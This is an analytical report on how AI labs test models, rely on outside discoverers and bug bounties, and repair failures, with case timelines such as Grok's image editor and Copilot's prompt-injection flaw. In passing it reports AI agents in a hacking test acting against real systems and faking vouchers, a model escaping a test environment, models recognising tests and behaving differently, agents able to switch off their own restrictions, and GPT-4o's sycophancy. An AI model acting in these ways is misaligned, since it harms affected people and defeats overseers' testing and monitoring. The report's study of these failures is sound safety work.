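Labs now also release models more often. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation done in partnership with a company in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. Between June and November 2026, METR published evaluations of four Claude models, two of them three weeks apart. Suppose a lab moves from one release a year, with 60 days of outside testing, to six releases with 10 days each. The testing per model falls by five-sixths, but the yearly total stays the same. Whether that is a decline depends on how much the models differ. If each is a small revision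 of the last, ten days may be enough.

Accidents have reduced outside testing too. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Earlier that summer, agents in one of the institute's hacking tests had acted against real people and systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking.

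Anthropic then paused some external hacking tests, and UK AISI paused its own riskiest ones. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluations, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The interruption seems to have been short, since Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, again covers testing by UK AISI.

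### Pauses, automation and models inside the lab

Several expensive decisions in 2026 suggest that the labs still care about safety work. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release while it made its research systems more secure. It paused training again in September after another model escaped from a test environment. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

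Delays are better evidence of a lab's priorities than promises are, because a lab gives up more by delaying. But a lab that stops training to secure its computers may still test the finished model no longer than it did before.

Some outside testing now also happens earlier. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. This gave Anthropic time to act on them, although METR had examined an early version of the model. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites this as an example of how outsiders can find what developers overlook.

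Automation makes staff hours a poor measure of how much testing a lab does. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI simulated for Astra would need 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. An automated monitor can review them far faster, so a lab could cut its testing staff and schedule while running many more tests.

The added tests may not cover the same things. An automated test checks for behaviour somebody thought to describe to the grader, whereas a biologist may notice a problem nobody had listed. Anthropic says it may leave out its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps human novices, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. This is a documented reduction in testing, and the reason for it is reasonable. It would be harder to defend if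 several small gains in capability added up to a large one and none of them triggered the full set of studies.

Testing before release also doesn't protect people from models that a lab is already using internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said such models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He suggested that switched-off safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some recent incidents, but cited no specific case. The labs now document some checks at this stage. OpenAI has its alignment evaluation, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews a model before internal use.

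### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, testers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, testers will see deletions in 6% of all tests. If it recognises 90%, they will see deletions in only 1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

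The labs have known for some time that models can recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests, which Anthropic called an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

A year later, Anthropic estimated how often this happens by examining the model's internal activity as well as its written output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how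 this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk because it thinks nothing is real. Readers can't correct the published results without knowing which is more common.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

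Catching bad behaviour after release, which testers might hope to do if they can't trust what they see beforehand, is also getting harder. The monitors used for this are often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

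These problems change the incentive to test. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model of release dates, a vendor keeps testing as long as another week removes enough risk to justify the delay. If an AI model recognises most tests as tests, another week of them removes less risk, so the lab has a reason to release sooner and watch what happens after release. The lab could instead spend the week on more realistic tests, which are possible for at least some kinds of work. Several models from late 2025 did little better than chance at telling one carefully built set of simulated coding sessions from real ones. Models have improved since then, so testers will have to keep improving their simulations.

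### Learning from release

Labs often release a model to a few users first. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to its Project Glasswing partners, and wrote that its findings would inform "the release of future Claude models" and their safeguards. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, partly because the monitoring reveals "opportunities to further improve alignment and safety".

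The labs have a good reason to do this. No test team can reproduce everything that customers will try, and real work differs from a test because the model's actions have real consequences, even if the model doubts that they do. A staged release also limits the damage from a flaw. If an agent deletes files on one task in 10,000, a thousand early users who each give it 100 tasks will see about ten incidents, which will probably be enough to reveal the problem. A launch to ten million such users would cause about 100,000 incidents.

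That benefit depends on the lab waiting long enough between stages to hear about the ten incidents and fix their cause. A gap of a few days, as with Astra, may be enough to reveal an obvious fault but leaves little time to fix one that is hard to reproduce. Mythos Preview is a much stronger example of restraint.

Anthropic's biological safeguards are the clearest sign that a lab relies on outsiders. In a system card, the company lists a bug bounty among the protections for models that may have crossed its first threshold, alongside automatic filters, access controls and quick responses to new jailbreaks. It believes these measures together keep the risk low, so it is counting on bounty hunters when it decides that a model is safe enough to release. The card also reports internal and external attempts to break the safeguards before launch, so the bounty adds to those tests and does not obviously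 replace them.

Still, early partners and bug bounty hunters report flaws privately, so each flaw they find does the lab little harm. In the economic models, that favours an earlier release.

### Crowding out or competition?

To show that outside discovery crowds out in-house testing, a researcher would need to know how many hours a lab spent testing before and after outsiders became more active. A drop in the total wouldn't be enough, because a rival's approaching launch could also cause it. The researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing hours spent on an area that a bounty covers with hours spent on one that it doesn't, as Zhou and colleagues compared Python with Java.

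Suppose a lab spends 1,000 hours testing each model's biology safeguards and another 1,000 testing its medical advice, then opens a bounty only for biology jailbreaks. These figures are invented.

| What happened | Biology testing after the bounty | Medical testing after the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to launch sooner | 700 hours | 700 hours |
| Crowding out | 700 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Both | 490 hours | 700 hours |

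Pressure to launch sooner should reduce testing in both areas, whereas crowding out should mainly reduce it in the area with the bounty. OpenAI doubled its reward for biology jailbreaks in July 2026, so such a study could compare testing before and after that date.

The comparison could still mislead. A lab is likely to open a bounty in the area that worries it most, and it may hire more testers there for the same reason, which would hide any reduction in internal testing caused by the bounty. If the lab moves its biologists to medical testing, the gap between the two areas will overstate how much testing was lost. The researcher would have to count computing time as well as staff hours, or a switch to automated tests would look like a cut in testing.

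Comparing labs would be even harder, because a lab with a more popular model has more users finding flaws in it and more money to pay its own testers. Outside scrutiny and in-house testing could therefore increase together even if each outside report made the lab a little less careful.

No lab has published the figures needed for any of these comparisons. The access times in the table can't replace them, because they measure how long contracted outsiders had with a model, not what the lab's own staff did. A lab that shortened outsiders' access while its own team worked as hard as before would be relying on outsiders less. UK AISI's absence from the tests of Mythos 5.1 may be more useful evidence, because if outside testing crowds out a lab's own, the lab should do more itself when outside testers leave. But the accident in the institute's tests also gave Anthropic a reason to examine the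 model more closely, so extra in-house testing would not show that Anthropic was replacing the institute's work.

OpenAI's public bug bounties probably didn't cause it to shorten its safety tests, though the timing is only weak evidence. The Financial Times reported the shorter tests in April 2025, 11 months before OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty. An older bounty covered ordinary software defects, not the biological risks that safety testers were looking for. Outside discovery in general could still have contributed, because users and researchers had long been posting jailbreaks for free, and OpenAI's managers may have come to expect it.

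Competition is the better-supported explanation for the shorter tests in 2025. City AM connected them with OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI, and the other summaries of the report also mention competitive pressure. But insiders are more likely to notice a deadline moved because a rival is about to launch than a manager's belief that the public will find whatever the lab misses. That belief could affect a testing budget without anyone discussing it.

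The two causes may also reinforce each other. A rival's launch makes each week of delay more damaging to a lab, and the expectation that outsiders will report flaws makes skipping a week of testing seem less risky. A researcher could test this by checking whether, before a rival's launch, labs cut testing more in areas where they receive many outside reports. The researcher could start with the releases of Fable 5.1 and Astra, which came two days apart.

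The disclosures researchers now propose would not necessarily supply the data needed to tell whether testing is shrinking. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose how they have tried to break their own safeguards, how much human review their models' work gets and what share of computing goes to internal models. Their table of examples doesn't include testing hours, the number of testers or how many flaws staff found before release. For commercially sensitive details, they suggest that labs publish a summary and give the rest to auditors or regulators in confidence. A lab could report its testing hours for each type of risk in the same way without telling its rivals how the tests work.

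## How are AI failures repaired, and how long does it take?

The main ways a lab can repair a failure found after release are to change the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, train it further, or withdraw the faulty version. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stopped one failure of its chatbot Grok within a day by switching off the bot's replies, but had not fully repaired another after five months.

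### Four kinds of patch

| Patch | Usual speed | What it can leave unrepaired | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system instruction | Hours | The tendency in the model itself | Answers in unrelated conversations |
| Input or output filter | Hours to weeks | Requests it doesn't recognise, and products it doesn't cover | Harmless requests that look like harmful ones |
| Further training | Weeks or longer | Cases unlike the training examples | Other abilities, or the readiness to help |
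| Rollback or withdrawal | Minutes to days | Harm already done, and the flaw itself if the feature returns | Everything useful about the feature |

These speeds are rough, since nobody has measured them across labs. Labs also combine the methods.

A system instruction, which is text that the developer adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, can cause a failure as well as fix one. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind the account Grok uses to answer people on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change had brought back some old instructions to be blunt without worrying about giving offence, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep people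 engaged. xAI's staff identified the harmful lines through experiments, including ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. The company then deleted the old instructions, reworked the code and published the new instructions.

It is debatable how much this repaired. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said that week that a fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and edited prompts "Band-Aids", according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI had not yet explained the cause, and she suspected it was an early trial of the company's next model. xAI's experiments make the old instructions the more likely trigger. But an instruction to be blunt shouldn't be enough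 to make a chatbot praise Hitler. The model could evidently already produce such replies, and deleting a few lines of instructions would not have changed that.

New instructions can also change answers that had nothing wrong with them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that, in the updated instructions, xAI told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and always assume bias in the media and on X. Someone who asked about an ordinary news story might therefore have got a different answer than they would have the week before.

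A filter is often a smaller model that checks a request before the main model answers it, or checks the answer before the user sees it. It can let harmful content through or block harmless content. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If it receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, it will block 990 harmful requests and miss 10. It will also block 9,990 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks will be harmless. If the lab loosens the filter to block fewer harmless requests, more harmful ones will get through.

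Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. The lab collects examples of the failure and trains the model towards better answers. This can reduce the tendency to fail itself, but the lab then effectively has a new model and should repeat its other tests, because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may start refusing similar but harmless ones. The model may also learn too narrow a lesson. For example, a coding agent that has learned not to delete virtual machines without asking might still delete a database.

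A rollback returns users to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It is quick because the lab has nothing new to build, but it also undoes whatever the update had improved. Withdrawing a feature takes it away from everyone who was using it properly. This also hurts the lab, which may be useful when a regulator wants a quick repair. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, argued in June 2026 that suspending Grok's image tool would give its owners an incentive to fix it quickly, but they refused to suspend it, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

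### Grok's image editor

Dufresne's office, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, investigated an unusually well-documented repair and published its findings in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to pictures on X that let users edit them with Grok, including pictures of other people. Users were soon making sexualised images of real women and children. X and xAI told the commissioner they learned of this on 28 December and started to investigate that day.

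On 8 January xAI blocked Grok's public account from producing such images and limited that account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to Grok's other versions, including its app and website. The first technical repair therefore came 11 days after the date the companies gave, and the extension came 17 days after it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number but judged the response too slow.

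The delay looks longer if measured from an earlier date. Users had been able to ask Grok's account to edit pictures since about April 2025, and sexualised edits of women's photographs began to surface that May.

Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported xAI's announcement that the block applied to all X users, including paying ones. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

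The repair did reduce the number of these images on X. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from late December, and in close to 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. In March, X told the commissioner that Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but did not give the total. If the starting figure was 3 million in 11 days, half would still be 1.5 million. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its own app. Without a count, it could not show that the repair had worked there, and in June the commissioner declared the complaint unresolved.

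Patching a model also leaves its earlier output online. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform that month. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), based on the same Wired investigation, added that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

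SpaceX, xAI's parent company since February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing, according to Clubic. An outside discovery can encourage testing only if the company expects it to be costly, and a company that foresaw a loss of that size would have had a strong reason to test first. But before the scandal, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk in its privacy assessment, and X did not update its assessment to cover the newer image model until March 2026.

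xAI had repaired the July failure within a day, and its next scandal began less than six months later. When it acknowledged the antisemitic posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported, the company wrote that "the millions of users on X" let it quickly identify where to improve the model's training. That is an open admission that it relied on the public to find failures. It does not prove that xAI tested less as a result, but there was little in-house effort to lose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The European Commission's investigation of X over the images was still open in December 2026.

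### How repairing a model differs from repairing a program

A lab that hosts its own model can patch it for everyone at once, which gives it less reason to test before release. But this doesn't work for programs that people install to run a model as an agent. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* (2026) lists a flaw in one such program, DeepSeek Harness, that let agents switch off their own restrictions. The fix came in a new version, so anyone running an older one remained exposed. A company that sells this kind of product has the same reasons to test before release as any other software vendor.

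AI repairs are also more often partial. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually remove that fault completely, whereas a lab may only make a bad answer rarer. If the lab halves the rate of a failure and use of the model then doubles, the number of failures will be back where it started.

Whether a lab with poor patches should test more depends on whether finding a flaw early gives it a better remedy. Suppose a flaw costs a lab $100,000 a month in refunds and complaints, the product stays on sale for a year, and any repair costs $50,000. The lab either finds the flaw in testing or learns of it after the product has been on sale for a month.

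| How well repairs work | Total cost if found after a month | Total cost if found before release | Saved by finding it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any repair removes the flaw | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Any repair halves the failures | $700,000 | $650,000 | $50,000 |
| A later patch halves them, but a redesign before release removes them | $700,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 |

If the lab can only halve the failures, testing is less useful than it would be for ordinary software, because the flaw remains either way. Testing is very valuable when the lab can still change the design or leave the feature out. The Canadian commissioner thought this was true of Grok's image editor. He found that xAI could probably have prevented the images by building in strong safeguards before launch, at a comparable cost and while still offering an editor.

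Besides jailbreaks, labs also share some flaws in how they deliver answers. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching encrypted internet traffic could identify the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the messages. They could identify their test topic almost perfectly for 17 of the 28 models they tried. They began telling the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, where both researchers work, in October. Other companies declined to act or did not answer. Each of the three defences the researchers tested made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

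A lab that looks for a shared flaw pays for the whole search, but its rivals get much of the benefit if it warns them, so each lab has a reason to leave the search to others. A lab may also expect less blame for a failure that every chatbot has. xAI did not have that excuse for its image editor, because Reuters showed that three rivals refused the same requests.

Publication can also show which labs are slowest to repair a shared flaw. According to PointGuard AI, a flaw made public in September 2026 let attackers run their own code through any of seven AI coding agents, several of which had no patch at the time. A lab that expects to be slow to repair flaws therefore has more reason to look for shared ones before release.

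The last difference concerns models whose weights are public. A lab can release a safer version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, and their owners can train the safeguards out. Testing before release is therefore the lab's last chance to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, which should make testing more valuable than it is for a hosted model. However, the harm happens on other people's computers, and the lab may bear little of it. This moral hazard is stronger than in the software models, because the lab doesn't even have to run the repair service. Some flaws can still be repaired. In the Whisper Leak tests, DeepSeek's R1 model was highly vulnerable on both DeepSeek's and Microsoft's services, but the leak came from how each company delivered the answers, so each could reduce it without changing the weights.

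### Which reports companies agree to act on

A private report leads to a repair only if the company accepts that something needs repair. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Of these companies, 40% ran bug bounties and 36% had no channel for reports. Only 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws, and their policies differed greatly by type of flaw.

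| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Hostile instructions in the model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies excluded reports that didn't demonstrate enough impact, and seven regarded the reported behaviour as normal for a model. Five objected that outsiders' results could not be reproduced reliably. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. These are fair reasons not to pay for each new jailbreak, since a hunter could collect repeated rewards for rewording the same request. But the exclusions leave finders with little to gain from reporting privately.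 Piao and colleagues collected the policies by August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, so some exclusions may have narrowed since.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a concrete time for responding to a report. Only 31% of the others had a section on response times, and the times ranged from a 90-day limit to "as soon as possible". A response target is weaker than a repair deadline, because a company can meet it by replying promptly that it won't do anything.

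Even a company that wants to repair a flaw may not get the information it needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's name and version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most reporting forms either have a field for the name alone or leave the other details to an open text box. An engineer who can't reproduce the failure then has to write back for more information, which adds to the repair time.

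Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Most incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies mainly addressed technical weaknesses. The failures that companies are least willing to accept through a bounty are therefore the ones that most often become public. In the simplified race between a firm and outsiders, a company should search hardest for those failures itself.

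### Eight repairs, from report to patch

In the security cases below, outside researchers examined the products. Varonis, a security company, found that a single click on a malicious link could expose a Microsoft Copilot user's data. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 and that patches arrived in August 2026. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), Copilot's answers to the researchers' questions revealed the flaw. Another security company, Radware, reported flaws in ChatGPT that could leak personal information. Last Week in AI, a newsletter, describes these as related to a flaw that OpenAI had patched 23 days before the report.

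A flaw in an Anthropic tool that connects its coding agent to GitHub, a website where developers share code, could have let an attacker take over projects that used the tool. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had fixed the flaw after a private report in January. Notion, which makes a note-taking program with an AI assistant, initially rejected a report that the assistant could leak data and fixed the flaw only after the finder went public, according to Breached.Company's *The lethal trifecta strikes four major AI agent vulnerabilities in five days*.

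The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had repaired them within one business day of CAISI's report.

| Case | Release | Private report | Publication | Company's acknowledgement | First repair | Recurrence or remaining flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
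| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | None known | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Unclear |
| Grok's sexualised images | 23–24 December 2025 | None known | Late December 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Unresolved in June 2026 |
| Control of ChatGPT's agent (CAISI) | July 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | By September 2025 | Within one business day of the report | Unclear |
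| Whisper Leak, several companies | Already in use | June 2025 | November 2025 | Varied; some never answered | August to October 2025 | Repairs partial; some companies declined |
| ChatGPT data leak (Radware) | Already in use | 26 September 2025 | After the repair | Unclear | 16 December 2025 | Followed a related flaw patched on 3 September |
| Notion AI data leak | Already in use | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | Rejected on 29 December 2025 | After publication | Unclear |
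| Microsoft Copilot data leak | Already in use | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's GitHub tool | Already in use | January 2026 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Unclear |

### Does publicity explain the faster repairs?

The two Grok failures became public immediately, and xAI made a first repair to one within a day of noticing it and to the other within 11 days. Repairs took 81 days from a private report for the ChatGPT data leak, two to four months for Whisper Leak, and about eight months for Copilot. At first glance, publicity seems to make repairs much faster.

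The Notion case is the best evidence that publicity prompts repairs, because the same company faced the same flaw with and without publicity. Notion closed the private report after five days without repairing the flaw, then repaired it once the finder had published. Publicity seems to have changed the company's mind about whether it had a flaw. But the finder presumably published because Notion had rejected the report, and one case can't show how often publication has this effect. By contrast, OpenAI took a day to repair the flaws CAISI reported, without public pressure. A government institute with a direct line to the lab's engineers may not need publicity to get a flaw repaired.

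The two public cases also involved a different kind of failure from the private ones. They involved offensive output, which xAI could reduce by pausing an account or blocking a type of request. The private cases involved security flaws, which companies may have to trace through several connected products. A lab might therefore repair offensive output faster than a data leak even if nobody outside knew about either. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied make this comparison harder, because they steer technical flaws towards private reports and leave harmful content to the public.

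The table shows the time to the first repair, which makes a company look faster if it quickly makes an incomplete repair. The ranking changes if we count the time until the failure is under control. Grok's image failure was still unresolved 165 days after xAI noticed it, about twice as long as OpenAI took to get the ChatGPT leak under control.

Publicity is also rarely the only pressure on a lab. Between xAI's first block on 8 January and its extension on the 14th, Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI may have been responding more to these actions than to the headlines, although the headlines probably helped prompt them.

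Selection could distort the comparison more than any of this. Suppose a lab receives private reports of 100 failures. It repairs 60 within five days, and nobody writes about them. It repairs another 30 after 90 days, and the researchers publish their timelines. It ignores the last 10, and the people who reported them give up. Users post another 100 failures on social media. Five attract wide attention, and the lab repairs them within five days. The other 95 go unnoticed and unrepaired. Someone who sees only the published timelines will conclude that the lab takes five days to repair a failure exposed publicly and 90 days to repair one reported privately. In fact the lab repaired 90% of the privately reported failures, most of them within five days, and only 5% of the public ones.

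Published cases could also make repairs look more common than they are, if ignored reports outnumber quiet repairs. Some ignored reports appear in a series of 2025 posts by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted how each AI company had responded. Some companies had fixed the flaws, but the software developer Simon Willison, who reviewed the posts in *The Summer of Johann*, called the number left unrepaired after 90 or 120 days alarming. Rehberger then published those flaws, which shows that a deadline doesn't guarantee a repair. His posts are less selective than most because they cover reports that didn't lead to a fix as well as those that did, but he still chose which products to examine.

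The table suggests that publicity can get a company to act on a flaw it had dismissed and can bring a rapid first response to offensive output. Eight selected cases are not enough for an AI equivalent of the estimate for software vendors, whose daily chance of issuing a patch was about 2.4 times as high after publication.

### No systematic study of repair times

No systematic study appears to have measured how long labs take to repair AI failures. The closest comparison is with ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models have changed vulnerability research, samples 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many vendors seem to use most of the time they have, as the 2008 model of disclosure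 would predict. OpenAI's 81 days for the ChatGPT leak was slightly faster than these medians, and Microsoft's eight months for Copilot was slower.

The medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed, and there may be many. In Patch the Planet, a programme that sends software developers bulk reports of flaws, 506 of 2,118 (24%) had been fixed by November 2026. The survey suggests that the chance of a repair depends on how the report reaches the code's owner. A study of AI repairs would need to include unrepaired cases, using the survival methods that Arora and colleagues applied to software.

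Such a study would also have to define a repair. Faulty code can be removed from a program, but a model may fail less often without ever reaching zero. Researchers could follow Reuters and send each model the same set of requests at regular intervals, recording how often it still fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, they would need about 430 requests in each round, far more than Reuters used. They would also have to keep the requests secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to pass the test without repairing the wider failure.

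## Do publicly exposed failures lead labs to add tests?

Fixing an exposed failure helps people using the current model, but the next model can fail in the same way unless the lab checks for the failure before release. Disclosure strengthens pre-deployment evaluation when it leads the lab to add a lasting test for the failure. This takes five steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
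|---|---|
| Someone exposes the failure | Nobody notices it, or the lab dismisses the report |
| The lab finds the cause | Several changes contributed, or the lab treats the symptom and moves on |
| The lab writes a test | The test copies the reported example and misses similar cases |
| The lab runs the test on later models | Staff skip it for minor updates, or later models recognise it as a test |
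| A bad result blocks release | Better results elsewhere, or the launch date, outweigh it |

If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would lead to a test that can stop a release.

A lab can also write such tests without any publicity. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reused ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and checked whether the new model repeated it. Users can flag an error to OpenAI without making it public. OpenAI also built a set of tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Public disclosure is therefore responsible for a new test only if the lab would not have written it anyway, based on a private report or what its own staff already knew.

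### Named and unnamed companies

An older case, in face analysis software, allows a comparison between companies that outsiders had exposed and companies they had not. This software guesses attributes such as gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese supplier, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misjudged the gender of less than 1% of lighter-skinned men and 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

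Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* in August 2018, six months after the first results came out. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
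| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The companies named in the first audit had all improved a great deal. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, could have read it and run a similar test on their own products, but Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about the same as IBM's and Face++'s had been in that audit. Either the unnamed companies had not learned to test themselves, or they had tested and not acted on the results. However, the first audit has no figures for either company, so their error rates may have been even higher before. Amazon also objected that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its product.

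A lower error rate is evidence that a company fixed its system, which it can do without testing more. But Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had revised its benchmarks as well as its training data, so at least one company seems to have changed how it tested. A company that adopts an outsider's test may still run it in a way that makes its product look better. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

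Later studies found similar problems in related tasks. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested the simpler task of finding a face in a noisy picture. The academic systems did worse on older people and masculine-looking people, and the commercial systems were always at least as biased as the academic ones, despite their makers' larger budgets and public commitments to fairness.

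IBM stopped selling general-purpose face analysis in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire a feature that guessed gender. Neither company had to keep testing a feature after withdrawing it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them even when that could hurt them. Users soon complained, and some set out to show how extreme the sycophancy could get. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and ChatGPT wrote them.

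OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what the company knew before releasing a sycophantic update. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns. It had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

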